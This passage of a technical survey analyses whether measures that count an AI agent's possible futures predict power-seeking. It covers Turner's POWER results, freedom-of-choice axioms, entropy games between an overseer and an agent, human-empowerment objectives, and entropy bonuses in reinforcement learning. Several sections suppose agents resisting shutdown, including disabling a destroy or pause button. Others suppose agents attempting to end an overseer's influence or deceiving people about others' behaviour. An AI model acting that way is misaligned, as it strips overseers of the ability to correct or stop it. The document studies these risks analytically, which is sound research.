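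In the accounts with buttons, the log leaves the full account's entropy rate at 1 bit per step, because the screen already shows every press. The log raises the restricted account's rate by 0.306 bits per step and the stop's by 1 bit per step, so all three rates equal 1 bit per step.

Turner replied that the log changes the best action only if the goals change too. A goal from the original environment does not depend on the log, so it favours the same actions as before. The advantage of survival disappears when we draw new goals that give every possible log its own reward. Such goals can easily reward any behaviour, for instance by giving a reward of 1 if the log begins with a chosen list of actions and 0 otherwise. Turner expected the goals people give to agents to have much more structure than that, and so expected instrumental convergence in practice.

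Turner also considered the log unphysical because, unlike a security camera, it goes on recording an agent's choices after the agent is destroyed. The critic answered that a "dead" agent could be one sealed in a box that is a tiny part of the world. It could still move around inside, and a complete description of the world would include its movements. The state of the world might even serve as the log. If the laws of motion are deterministic and reversible, the present state determines every earlier state, and therefore the agent's past actions, unless two actions had exactly the same effect. In the post, Turner accepts this for an agent that observes the whole world. An agent that sees only part of it can still lose track of differences, so its histories can merge.

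The participants also disagreed about whether the choice of description is arbitrary. Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man result relies on there being a single final state in which the ghost has eaten the player. If "eaten" were really an astronomical number of different states, most reward functions would favour being eaten. Turner answered that the agent's design determines what information it receives and what actions it can send, and the world determines the rest. The claim that "eaten" contains many states is therefore testable, and for Pac-Man it is false. Another participant objected that designers still choose the agent's inputs and outputs, so the arbitrary choice is only made earlier. Turner accepted that different designs give different graphs, but saw the design of a particular agent as a matter of fact.

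Turner's answer limits the number of states but does not determine which differences between them matter. An agent can only have goals about differences it can represent, but it may be indifferent to most of those. The critic's example was a sales chatbot whose state is all the text written so far. If the chatbot can go on writing after the customer has closed the window, that text still counts as part of the state, and POWER is the same everywhere. Yet a chatbot that wants to make a sale has a strong reason to keep the customer from leaving.

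The critic suggested weighting goals by how likely we are to meet an AI system that has them, which would probably favour goals with short descriptions. That would rule out most goals about the log, because an arbitrary list of which 50-press sequences are good and which are bad needs one bit per sequence, or about 140 terabytes. Turner doubted this would be enough, because some simple rules also depend on past actions. For example, an agent could read its presses as a binary number and prefer larger numbers. This goal takes one sentence to state and gives every sequence a different value. Neither could settle the matter from the graph alone, and both appealed to what realistic goals are like.

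### Dreamland

Thorstad turns the same difficulty into a dilemma. He replaces the shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' two-room example with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. The states are harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that, for most reward functions, entering Dreamland is at least as good as entering a room.

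Even a small Dreamland makes this preference strong. If it has 100 states, with rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, its POWER is 100/101, or about 0.99, compared with 2/3 for the full account. A patient agent would prefer Dreamland for about 98% of reward functions, because the best of the 102 states is usually there. Dreamland also has 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of 50 steps.

One response is to accept the result. Thorstad argues that the danger would then be easy to remove, because we could teach AI systems about Dreamland and most of them would choose to go there and count sheep. The other response is that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this view but points out that it gives up the counting argument. If a large network of states can be worth no more to an agent than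 a single state, we can infer little about whether the agent will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

The first response has a problem if agents can count sheep while they work, as an agent with a full account presumably could. If that agent has the same three thoughts available at each step as the stopped agent, it has 6⁵⁰ sequences against 3⁵⁰, which is again 2⁵⁰ times as many. Splitting every step into the same number of variants adds the same amount to every entropy rate and leaves the differences unchanged. So Dreamland attracts most agents only if it offers something they cannot have elsewhere and value for its own sake.

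The second response saves the conclusion that agents avoid shutdown by assuming that the agent cares only about the outside world. Such an agent has one future in Dreamland and one if it shuts down, because the world carries on without it in both cases. It still has many futures in the rooms if what it does there affects the world. This argument works for any size of Dreamland, but it depends on the agent's goals, so Thorstad is right that the number of states cannot support the conclusion by itself.

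### Measuring freedom of choice

Economists had already met this problem when they tried to measure how much freedom a set of options gives a person. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms:

- Any two sets with only one option give equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
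- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare.

Anyone who accepts all three conditions must rank sets by counting their options. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) gives the proof. All single options tie, and adding a common option to two tied sets leaves them tied. We can then show that any two sets of the same size tie by swapping options one at a time. If one set is larger, part of it ties with the smaller set, and each further option adds freedom, so the larger set ranks higher.

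Pattanaik and Xu themselves thought this rule naive. *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004) discusses their example about transport. Having only a train gives the same freedom as having only a blue car. If we add a red car to each, the third axiom implies that a train and a red car give no more freedom than a blue car and a red car.

Amartya Sen objected that the axioms also ignore what people want. In his example, as Barberà and colleagues report it, a person would like to walk home from the office. It would be absurd to say that this person has as much effective freedom when allowed only to hop home on one leg as when allowed only to walk. By similar reasoning, someone who can already walk gains nothing from permission to hop. Both problems apply to the stopped agent's three thoughts, which may be nearly identical and worthless to the agent.

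Many people seem to judge freedom by counting options. In *Freedom counts*, a study across several countries, Ferreira et al. found that a large majority of participants used rules based on size to rank sets of options by freedom. The rules they used to rank the same sets by welfare varied considerably. A count may therefore match an ordinary idea of freedom and still be a poor guide to which set a person would choose.

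Jones and Sugden wanted to count only significant options, which they defined as those that some reasonable person would prefer to everything else in the set. Adding a significant option should increase freedom, and adding any other option should leave it unchanged. These rules contradict the principle that all single options tie. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Having both options then gives more freedom than having only hopping, but the same freedom as having only walking. It follows that walking alone gives more freedom than hopping alone.

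Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, study a related rule for comparing two sets of options. They combine the sets, find the options whose removal would reduce the freedom that the combined set gives, and count how many of these come from each set. If every option passes this test, the rule is the same as plain counting. Otherwise it can produce a cycle. Suppose that anyone who would take a bus would rather have a car, but some people would prefer one of two bicycles to a bus or a car. Three bus routes beat the two bicycles by three to two, and the bicycles beat the car by two to one. But the car beats the bus routes by one to zero, because nobody needs a bus if there is a car. Giving each set a single number could not reproduce this cycle, so a rule that discounts redundant options may not give each position a score as an entropy rate does.

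Other proposals take into account how different the options are. Pattanaik and Xu later suggested sorting similar options into groups and counting the groups. As van Hees points out, this ignores degrees of difference, so a choice between a blue train and a red bus gives as much freedom as one between a blue train and a glass of red wine. Van Hees tries to use distances between options instead, on the principle that if two sets give equal freedom, a new option should add more to the set it is further from.

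This leads to a contradiction if we measure the distance from a new option to the nearest option already in the set. For example, with holidays of one, two, three or four weeks, {1} ties with {4}. Three weeks is further from one than from four, so adding it to both sets puts {1, 3} ahead of {3, 4}. Two weeks is one week away from the nearest option in each of those sets, so adding it keeps {1, 2, 3} ahead of {2, 3, 4}. But if we add two weeks first and three weeks second, the same reasoning puts {2, 3, 4} ahead of {1, 2, 3}.

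Van Hees finds similar contradictions when distance is measured to the furthest option, or as a mixture of the distances to the nearest and furthest. Adding up the distances to all the options avoids these contradictions, but then a near-copy of one option can add a great deal of freedom if the rest of the set is far away. Adding an axiom against rewarding near-copies brings the contradictions back. Van Hees takes these results as support for approaches with different starting points. Nehring and Puppe's, for example, bases the diversity of a set on the attributes of its options, so someone must say which attributes count.

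### Counting only the differences that matter

The corresponding fix for an agent is to group its trajectories into classes and count the classes. Two trajectories belong to the same class if they have equal value under every goal being considered. If no goal concerns the stopped agent's thoughts, its 3⁵⁰ sequences form one class and its entropy rate returns to zero.

Merging trajectories in this way can lower an entropy rate but never raise it. Every class contains at least one trajectory, so classes never outnumber trajectories at any horizon, and their number cannot grow at a faster rate. The rate stays the same if the number of trajectories per class grows more slowly than exponentially. For example, if no goal concerns the first ten steps in the full account, each class contains 1,024 sequences, but the rate is still 1 bit per step.

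The matrix method needs a correction after merging, because different paths may now count as the same future. The stopped agent with three thoughts has the matrix (3), with one arrow for each thought. If the thoughts make no difference, the three arrows count as one and the matrix becomes (1). In a more complicated graph, two paths can pass through different states and still belong to the same class. The standard solution is to build a new graph in which each state is the set of old states the agent could be in, given the differences recorded so far. Paths in the new graph correspond one to one with classes.

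Merging can also remove the difference between two positions without reducing either rate to zero. Suppose option 1 writes to a shared disk, and goals depend only on whether the agent writes at least once in each successive pair of steps. Over 50 steps there are 25 pairs, so the full account has 2²⁵ classes, or about 34 million. The restricted account has the same number, because the agent can produce every pattern of active and idle pairs without writing twice in a row. Both rates are therefore 0.5 bits per step, and the full account loses its 34,000-fold advantage.

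The repair therefore depends on knowing which goals to consider. If we allow every goal that can distinguish one trajectory from another, no trajectories merge and the count is the same as before. If we consider only whether a single task succeeds, there are at most two classes. The graph does not determine which set of goals to use between these extremes.

The classes also give a rare goal as much influence as a common one. A single goal that ranks every sequence of thoughts is enough to split the stopped agent's one class into 3⁵⁰, however unlikely it is that any agent has that goal. To avoid this we have to weight the goals by their probability, which means averaging over goals instead of counting futures. POWER does this for reward functions. The economist Kreps had earlier proposed a similar formula for people who are uncertain about their own future preferences:

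value of a set A = sum over possible preferences s of p(s) × (utility under s of the best option in A).

Barberà and colleagues explain which rankings of sets this formula can produce. A set must rank at least as high as any set it contains. Also, if adding some options to a set does not improve it, adding them must still not improve it once the set has gained other options. Any ranking that meets these two conditions fits the formula for some choice of utilities and probabilities. If the ranking has no ties, the first condition is enough. So when neither of two sets contains the other, as with the full account and the stopped agent's thoughts, their ranking depends on the goals and probabilities that go into the average.

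Suppose 99% of possible goals concern only the sequence of screens, and the other 1% also distinguish every sequence of a stopped agent's thoughts. If the agent can have those thoughts only when stopped, and each distinguishable future has an independent utility, the full account is best for nearly all goals in the larger group and stopping is best for nearly all in the smaller group. Stopping is therefore best for about 1% of all goals. Counting every sequence gave a figure of almost 100%, and counting without thoughts gave almost zero. Doubling the horizon would push those two figures even closer to 100% and zero, but would barely change the 1%.

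## What changes when others can narrow or widen the set?

So far, only the agent's own choices and chance have determined which futures stay open. An agent that works among people and other AI systems also depends on what they allow and what they contribute. They can make a step permanent even when a way back exists, because somebody else may control it. (Numbers without a named source are original calculations, as in earlier sections.)

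### Entropy games

*Entropy Games and Matrix Multiplication Games* (Asarin, Cervelle and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which two players compete over how many futures a third party, the People, has. Despot tries to make that number grow as slowly as possible, Tribune tries to make it grow as fast as possible, and the People have no strategy. In the version used in *The operator approach to entropy games* (Akian, Gaubert and colleagues, 2019), Despot moves first in each turn, Tribune replies, and the People can then make any move that those two choices leave open. The payoff is the factor by which the number of possible histories grows per turn, so it depends on everything the People could do, whatever they actually do. Its base-2 logarithm is an entropy rate.

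Let V_k(s) be the number of k-turn histories from state s when both players play as well as possible. With no turns left there is one history, the empty one, so V_0(s) = 1. For longer games,

V_k(s) = min over Despot's moves of [max over Tribune's replies of (the sum of V_{k−1} over the states the People can move to)].

If neither player ever has more than one move, this is the ordinary matrix count.

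One of Akian and colleagues' examples is small enough to solve by hand. We can describe it as a dispute over an account that is suspended, open or cooling off.

- When the account is suspended, Despot can keep it suspended or refer the case to Tribune. Tribune can also keep it suspended, or can let the People choose between open and cooling off.
- When it is open, Despot has no choice. Tribune can suspend it or let the People choose between open and cooling off.
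- When it is cooling off, Despot can insist that it goes back to open, which leaves the People one move. Despot can also refer the case to Tribune, who can insist on the same thing or let the People choose between open and cooling off.

S, O and C are the counts for suspended, open and cooling-off accounts. Despot never refers a suspended account, so S stays at 1. Tribune never suspends an open account, so the new O is the old O + C. Despot always insists on reopening an account that is cooling off, so the new C is the old O. The counts (S, O, C) start at (1, 1, 1) and become (1, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (1, 5, 3). O and C again follow the Fibonacci numbers, so the People's entropy rate is 0.694 bits per turn from an open or cooling-off account. It is 0 from a suspended account because S stays at 1. The open account works like the restricted account of earlier sections, except that Despot's choices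 now impose the rule against using option 1 twice in a row.

The rate from all three positions would be 1 bit per turn if Despot chose as Tribune would, and 0 if Tribune chose as Despot would.

The graph of this game is strongly connected, since there is a route from a suspended account to an open one and back. For a lone agent, that would guarantee equal rates, but here the rates differ because Despot can block the route forever. When others are involved, the delay bound therefore needs the stronger condition that the agent can complete the route back whatever they do. An AI system that its operators could restart at any time may likewise stay shut down permanently, because it cannot make them restart it.

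Asarin and colleagues prove that every entropy game has a definite value. Despot can keep the growth factor from rising above this value, and Tribune can keep it from falling below, even if the other player knows their strategy in advance. Each can do so by always taking the same action in a given state. Once both players use such strategies, the game reduces to an ordinary graph whose largest eigenvalue is the game's value.

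These results depend on each player being free to choose separately in every state. Asarin and colleagues also study games in which players choose among packages that each fix the rules for all states at once. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every game of this kind, whether the maximising player can guarantee a growth factor of at least 2.

Even ordinary entropy games can be hard to solve. If each player has two actions in each of 30 states, there are 2⁶⁰ pairs of fixed strategies. Asarin and colleagues show that, given the right strategy for one player, it is quick to check whether the game's value is above or below a given number, but finding that strategy may take much longer. Akian and colleagues give a method that is fast if Despot has a real choice in only a small, fixed number of states. It tries each of Despot's strategies in turn, which works because Tribune's best response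 to any one of them is easy to compute. The method isn't guaranteed to be fast when Tribune is the one with few choices. An overseer playing Despot who can intervene at only a few points could therefore calculate how much those interventions slow the growth of an agent's options, even in a large system. Asarin and colleagues suggest a similar use in computer security, where Despot is a policy that limits how much information can leak through a hidden channel.

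### Does gaining options mean taking power from others?

Suppose an agent has three options at every step, and an overseer always removes one. The agent then has 2⁵⁰ possible sequences of 50 steps. Without the overseer it would have 3⁵⁰, about 640 million times as many. Now suppose the agent instead has a partner whose cooperation adds a fourth option. Ending the partnership would reduce the count from 4⁵⁰ to 3⁵⁰, dividing it by about 1.8 million.

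| What the other party does at each step | Agent's options with the other party | Agent's options alone | Effect of ending the relationship on the 50-step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes one | 2 | 3 | Multiplies it by 640 million |
| Supplies one | 4 | 3 | Divides it by 1.8 million |
| Removes one and supplies one | 3 | 3 | None |
| Removes one and supplies two | 4 | 3 | Divides it by 1.8 million |

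An agent that wants more options therefore has a reason to get rid of others only if they remove more options than they add. But it may still have a reason to control them. In the last row, an agent that could end the veto and keep the two supplied options would have five options per step and about 70,000 times as many sequences. If the other party would stop cooperating without its veto, the agent does better by accepting the veto and keeping the help. People's ability to withhold their help can protect their ability to object, as long as the agent cannot get that help elsewhere.

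How long the dependence lasts also matters. If the agent could learn to supply the fourth option itself within 20 steps, losing the partner would divide the count by at most (4/3)²⁰, or about 315, however long the horizon. If the overseer were due to leave after 20 steps, removing the overseer now would multiply the count by at most about 3,300.

Tarsney gives an example in which power is not rivalrous at all. A group of friends is ordering a pizza, and each would accept whatever toppings anyone else suggested. Each can therefore bring about any possible order, and so has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. When people want different things and will not defer, one person can be sure of getting an outcome only if the others cannot prevent it. Power is then at least partly rivalrous, and an agent that seeks it will to some extent try to disempower others. Tarsney leaves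 open exactly when this happens.

There are formal results for two extreme cases. Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* extends POWER, Turner and colleagues' measure, to several players. According to a follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, the project proved that POWER is scarce in constant-sum games, where any gain for one player is a loss for the others. For games where all players have the same payoffs, the project had a partial result that POWER is not scarce in the relevant sense. Most relationships between people and AI systems would fall between these two cases. However, agents can conflict even when their goals are unrelated rather than opposed, as Harris and Suo's maze showed.

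Gallow points out that if power means the ability to pursue one's own ends, we have no reason to assume that an AI's power and humanity's are zero-sum. Having more options than others can also cause resentment and competition, which an agent may reasonably count as a reason against having them. In power-seeking plans, the bias towards later choice conflicts with the bias towards certainty, and in an online discussion of the paper Gallow had "no idea" which would be stronger in a given case.

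In the overseer example, suppose the agent can try to end the overseer's influence but will be stopped permanently if it fails. The attempt raises the average number of sequences if its chance of success is above one in 640 million. With the independent Gaussian utilities used earlier, an agent at a long horizon would need about a 79% chance of success to prefer the attempt. Averaging the count over success and failure therefore greatly overstates how willing an agent would be to start a fight.

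### Human power as an objective

Some researchers propose giving an AI the role of Tribune, in which it tries to widen people's options without needing to know what they want. Early versions used empowerment, which measures how much information a person's actions can carry about later states of the world. Maximising it for one person can harm others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase a user's empowerment in small grid worlds that also contained a bystander. The assistants could move boxes that blocked people's paths. Compared with a reference assistant, they reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of randomly generated layouts, depending on the conditions. Their objective didn't include the bystander's options, so the harm was a side effect. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and the rate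 of harm varied greatly between objectives on the same layouts.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that covers everyone affected. They measure one person's power as

W = log₂ [sum over possible goals of (probability that the person could achieve the goal)^ζ].

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, with a suggested value of 2. A person who can choose with certainty among k goals has log₂ k bits of power. With ζ = 2, a person who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different possible results, has log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits. The measure therefore counts reachable goals but gives less weight to those the person can't reach reliably.

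If every 50-step sequence is a separate goal and the person makes no mistakes, W is 50 bits for the full account, 34.9 for the restricted account and 0 for the stop. W divided by the number of steps approaches the entropy rate as the sequences get longer. If goals concern only whether the last screen shows 0 or 1, W is 1 bit for both accounts, so it still depends on which futures count as different. Heitzig and Potham (2026) warn in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that a poor choice of goals or level of detail could lead an AI to "wishful thinking" about how much power people have.

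Heitzig and Potham's measure differs from a plain count when people make mistakes. Suppose a person picks the intended one of k actions with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer errors. An AI that maximises W would offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options, which give the person 2.4 bits of power. Offering 100 would reduce this to 1.5 bits, because the person would choose the intended action only 17% of the time. Heitzig and Potham contrast this with an AI that maximises empowerment, which would offer as many options as it could.

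In a grid-world test, a robot had to help a person behind a locked door. It didn't know where the person wanted to go, so it treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. That is a good result for a method that never infers the person's goal, but the world was tiny and had only one person.

To combine several people's power, Heitzig and Potham add up 2^(−ξW) over everyone and try to keep the total small. This gives most weight to the people with the least power. With their 2025 choice of ξ = 1, if two people have one bit each, no gain for one can make up for taking the other's last bit. The protection weakens as the group grows. If three people have one bit each, the AI would take one person's last bit if it could raise the other two above two bits each. In their 2026 paper, they prove that the protection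 holds against gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 others. Protecting one person against gains by eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33.

The objective can also reward deception. Heitzig and Potham expect that an AI might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if accurate beliefs would make it harder for those people to achieve their goals. The AI might also gain more power than the people it helps, for example through research that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising false beliefs directly, and call for independent attempts to find further faults.

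An AI with this objective may also resist being switched off for good. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. In most cases it leaves the pause button working, because a paused robot can resume helping, and disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently. If it considers its help valuable enough, it may disable the pause button too. The partner example suggests why an AI would disable a destroy button. Help that gives a person four options per step instead of three adds about 21 bits over 50 steps, while the choice of whether to press a destroy button adds at most one bit. An AI that simply averaged bits would disable the button if it thought the chance of a person pressing it was above about 5%.

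## Which training objectives reward keeping many futures open?

Some objectives pay an agent for acting unpredictably and credit each action with the unpredictability it allows later. An agent that maximises such an objective tends to choose the larger set of continuations even if it has no goals at all. A penalty for departing from a reference policy looks similar but has no such effect unless a constraint comes with it. (Numbers without a named source are original calculations, as before.)

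### A bonus for randomness

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Many methods add an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the agent's choices. If the agent takes action a with probability p_a, the bonus for that step is the sum of p_a × ln(1/p_a) over its actions. The bonus is zero if the agent is certain to take one action, and reaches its maximum, ln k, if the agent is equally likely to take each of its k available actions.

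Suppose there is no other reward, every action has one certain result, the agent doesn't discount later steps, and the bonus has a weight of one. Let V_k(s) be the largest total bonus the agent can expect over k steps from state s. With no steps left, the total is 0, or ln 1, and there is one continuation, the empty one. Now suppose that the value of every state with k − 1 steps left is ln N_{k−1}, the logarithm of its number of continuations. If action a leads to state s_a, then

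V_k(s) = max over p of the sum of p_a × [ln(1/p_a) + ln N_{k−1}(s_a)].

Let q_a be the share of the k-step continuations from s that begin with a, which is N_{k−1}(s_a)/N_k(s). Substituting this into the sum turns it into

ln N_k(s) − the sum of p_a × ln(p_a/q_a).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities p differ from q. It is never negative and is zero only if p and q are the same. The value of the state is therefore ln N_k(s), which the agent reaches only by taking each action with probability proportional to the number of continuations that action leaves. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) proves a weighted version, in which the value is the logarithm of a total weight minus a KL divergence.

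An agent that follows this rule is equally likely to carry out any of its viable sequences. In the three-account example with 50 further steps, it therefore chooses the full account with probability 0.99997, which is the full account's share of all the sequences. We couldn't predict the agent's behavior from that share alone, because we also needed an assumption about how the agent picks among the sequences, which the entropy bonus provides.

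We can also calculate how much reward the agent would give up to avoid the restricted account. If the bonus has weight α, the restricted account would need an extra reward of 10.4α to be as likely a choice as the other account at 50 steps. The required reward rises by 0.21α with each further step. With α = 0.01, it is 0.10 at 50 steps and passes 1 at about 470 steps.

Discounting limits the effect. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) derives the discounted rule. For a bonus of weight one and actions with certain outcomes, let z = e^(γV), where V is a state's value and γ is the discount factor. Then z^(1/γ) for a state equals the sum of z over the states the agent can reach next. When γ is 1, this is the ordinary recurrence for counting paths. With an unlimited horizon, the odds of the full account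 against the restricted one are about 1.1 billion to 1 at γ = 0.99, but only 6 to 1 at γ = 0.9.

A strict task can eliminate the effect. If the agent must use option 1 exactly once, the two accounts have the same number of viable continuations, so the agent is equally likely to choose either.

When results are uncertain, the agent averages the logarithms of the counts instead of the counts themselves. Suppose the agent has a restricted account and 50 steps left, and can gamble on getting the full account. If the gamble fails, it is stopped permanently. The agent is more likely to gamble than to stay if the risk of being stopped is below 30%. If it averaged the counts, it would favour the gamble even with a 1 in 30,000 chance of success.

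Training can cancel the preference for larger sets of futures if it rewards randomness at each state the agent visits but doesn't credit earlier actions for leading there. An agent with no other reward then picks each of the three accounts a third of the time. The preference can also disappear if every state offers the same number of actions, as when a stopped agent can keep pressing dead buttons. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023) studies a setting where the agent has the same actions in every state. It shows that when each action has only one possible result, the policy whose trajectories are most random picks every action with equal probability.

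### A penalty for leaving a reference policy

A reference-policy penalty reduces the agent's reward based on the KL divergence between its action probabilities and those of a fixed reference policy. With no other reward, the best possible total is zero, which the agent gets from any state by copying the reference. It therefore chooses the full account exactly as often as the reference does.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the two recurrences. The entropy bonus gives every available action a weight of 1, so a state with more actions has a larger sum. The penalty replaces these weights with the reference policy's probabilities, which add up to 1 in every state. Even if the reference is uniform, the penalty subtracts the logarithm of the number of actions from the entropy, which cancels the advantage of having more actions. In their grid-world simulation, an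 agent with only this penalty entered a death state as readily as any other state, and it died quickly.

This changes if the agent must survive, meaning it must avoid certain states for all n steps. Suppose also that each action has only one possible result. The recurrence then adds up the reference policy's probabilities over the surviving sequences only, so the value of a state is the logarithm of the probability that the reference policy would survive from there. The best policy is the reference policy conditioned on survival. *Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory* (2021) similarly describes the general problem as inferring what the agent would do given that its trajectory is optimal.

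The reference affects how strongly the constraint pulls the agent towards the full account. Suppose that the reference chooses between the two accounts at random, and that using option 1 twice in a row in the restricted account counts as failure.

| How often the reference uses option 1 | Chance that it survives 50 steps in the restricted account | Odds that the trained agent chooses the full account |
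|---|---|---|
| 50% of steps | 0.003% | 34,000 to 1 |
| 1% of steps | 99.5% | 1.005 to 1 |

In the first row, the penalty and the constraint together give the same odds as an entropy bonus. *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling* (2020) finds a similar equivalence when actions have deterministic results. The two kinds of training are identical if the reference makes every trajectory equally likely. In the second row, the reference almost never breaks the rule, so the agent gains little by moving to an account without the rule.

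Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning have often used a penalty of this kind, with an earlier version of the model as the reference, though some published methods omit it. None of the papers discussed here establishes which terms were in the training objectives of the leading models of 2026. Even an entropy bonus might not draw a language model towards wider permissions, because its basic actions are tokens (words or parts of words), and it normally has the same tokens available whether or not its commands have any effect. The number of possible token sequences of a fixed length is then the same in every account. If the model can end its output early, a bonus summed over all tokens would favour continuing, because ending gives up every later choice.

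### Staying away from failure

Massiani and colleagues study the entropy bonus in tasks where the agent must never enter certain failure states. Their agent maximises

expected reward + α × expected entropy of its choices,

with both terms discounted over time, and it may use only actions that keep it in the viability kernel, from which it can avoid failure indefinitely. The weight α is called the temperature. In a state with m viable actions, the agent can earn at most ln m in entropy, so it tends to avoid states where the constraint has removed actions. It also tends to avoid states that lead to those, though less strongly the further away they are.

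The "fenced cliff" is a small grid with a cliff of three forbidden squares in the middle of the bottom row and target squares down the right-hand side. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, can move in four directions, and loses one point for every action before it reaches a target. A fence removes any move over the cliff, so the agent has fewer actions in the neighbouring squares. As the temperature rises, the agent's most likely route moves further from the cliff and takes longer. If only entropy matters, the most likely route from the left side leads to the top-left corner instead of the target.

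The agent keeps receiving the entropy bonus after it reaches a target, where all four actions leave it in the same place, so the bonus counts actions that have no effect. This becomes a problem when Massiani and colleagues remove the fence, because an agent that has gone over the cliff also has four actions that do nothing, and it can receive as much entropy bonus there as in the open. They add a penalty for failure to keep the agent away from the cliff, but a high enough temperature outweighs any fixed penalty. A preference for more actions therefore protects the agent from failure only if failure leaves it with fewer actions or carries a large enough penalty.

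Massiani and colleagues prove that, in the constrained problem, raising the temperature never lowers the expected entropy of the best policy from any viable state, and moves that policy towards the one that maximises entropy alone. They also prove that, without the constraint, a large enough penalty brings the best policy arbitrarily close to the best constrained policy. No finite penalty makes the two identical, because the unconstrained agent always gives every action some probability. But if the penalty is large enough, an agent that always takes the unconstrained policy's most probable action never enters a failure state.

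Their evidence that this agent also withstands disturbances comes from simulations, not a proof. They simulated a pendulum that should not fall over and a one-legged hopping robot. They trained policies for each machine without disturbances, using 25 random seeds per temperature. They then tested each policy for 100 episodes, adding random noise to its most probable actions. The table shows how often the machines avoided failure when the noise could be up to half the maximum control input.

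| Training temperature | Pendulum | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 95% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 83% |

The pendulum was rewarded for leaning towards 40°, which was too far to recover from. At higher temperatures it stayed closer to upright, which was safer but earned less reward. The hopper's results varied widely between training runs. At high temperatures it sometimes learned to stand still, which kept it safe but didn't accomplish its task.

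In these tasks, keeping options open makes an agent cautious in a way its designers want. The same mechanism would lead an agent to avoid being switched off if shutdown left it with fewer actions and the rest of its reward did not make up for the loss.

Massiani and colleagues also explain why they measure the entropy of the agent's actual choices instead of counting the viable actions in each state it visits. An agent could score well on that count by visiting states with many viable actions, even if most of those actions lead to states with almost no viable actions. Entropy rewards the agent only for actions it takes with some probability, so the agent has a reason to avoid states where most of the actions are poor.

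### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed that a system could behave intelligently if a force pushed it towards states with more possible futures. The force is

F = T × ∇S(x, τ),

where S is the entropy of the paths the system might follow from state x over the next τ seconds, ∇ gives the direction and steepness of its fastest increase, and T sets the strength of the force. In one demonstration, a pendulum hanging from a sliding pivot swings up and balances upright. Hewitt (2013), in *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces*, reports that it has a greater variety of options for its future motion from there.

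*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) describes a version in which all available future paths are equally likely, so the system moves to each possible next state with a probability proportional to the number of paths available from that state. This is the same rule that the entropy bonus produces, but it counts paths through states instead of sequences of actions, so two actions with the same result count once. Random events still count in full if the state records them, including the tosses of a coin-tossing machine next to a stopped agent.

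Critics questioned whether the entropy of random paths can produce the force. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, points out that if time advances in discrete steps, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies added at each step. If the random disturbances are equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same amount. A hanging pendulum then has the same path entropy as an upright one, so the force is zero. Kappen considers the theory's description of continuous time incomplete. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, calls the claim that such systems maximise the diversity of their future paths "only partially true".

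Kappen's argument resembles the earlier one about regular trees, where no position has an advantage. But Kappen notes that if the system stops when it hits a wall, its path entropy can depend on where it starts, because some paths end early. As with the entropy bonus, the preference then comes from a constraint that removes more futures from some states than from others.

### Maximum occupancy

The maximum occupancy principle of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gives random events a separate weight. Their agent has no external reward and maximises

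the expected sum of γᵗ × [α × entropy of the action + β × entropy of the next state, given the action],

where t is the number of steps from now. The weight α applies to the agent's own choices and β to chance. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure of how much of the space of paths an agent occupies that gives more credit for rarer paths, varies smoothly and adds up over successive steps.

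In one experiment, an agent lived in a grid of four rooms with food in a corner of each. It could move in up to eight directions or do nothing, and it lost one unit of energy per step. If its energy ran out, it died and could then only do nothing. With α = 1 and β = 0, it visited all four rooms when it had plenty of energy and headed almost directly for food when it had little. A comparison agent was rewarded for staying alive and took a random action 45% of the time, which made it survive about as long as the first agent, but it spent most of its time near one food source. An agent that always moved at random died before seeing much of the grid.

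The occupancy agent tries to survive because the designers gave a dead agent only one action. If a dead agent could still choose among nine actions that did nothing, the formula would give death at least as high a value as life. When β is zero, the measure counts two actions with the same result the same as two actions with different results. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) treats occupancy as one of several theories in which an agent maximises entropy under constraints.

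To test the effect of noise, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made the agent move at random in one of the rooms, whatever action it chose. Agents with a larger β spent more time in that room. More far-sighted agents spent less time there, because they couldn't reliably reach food.

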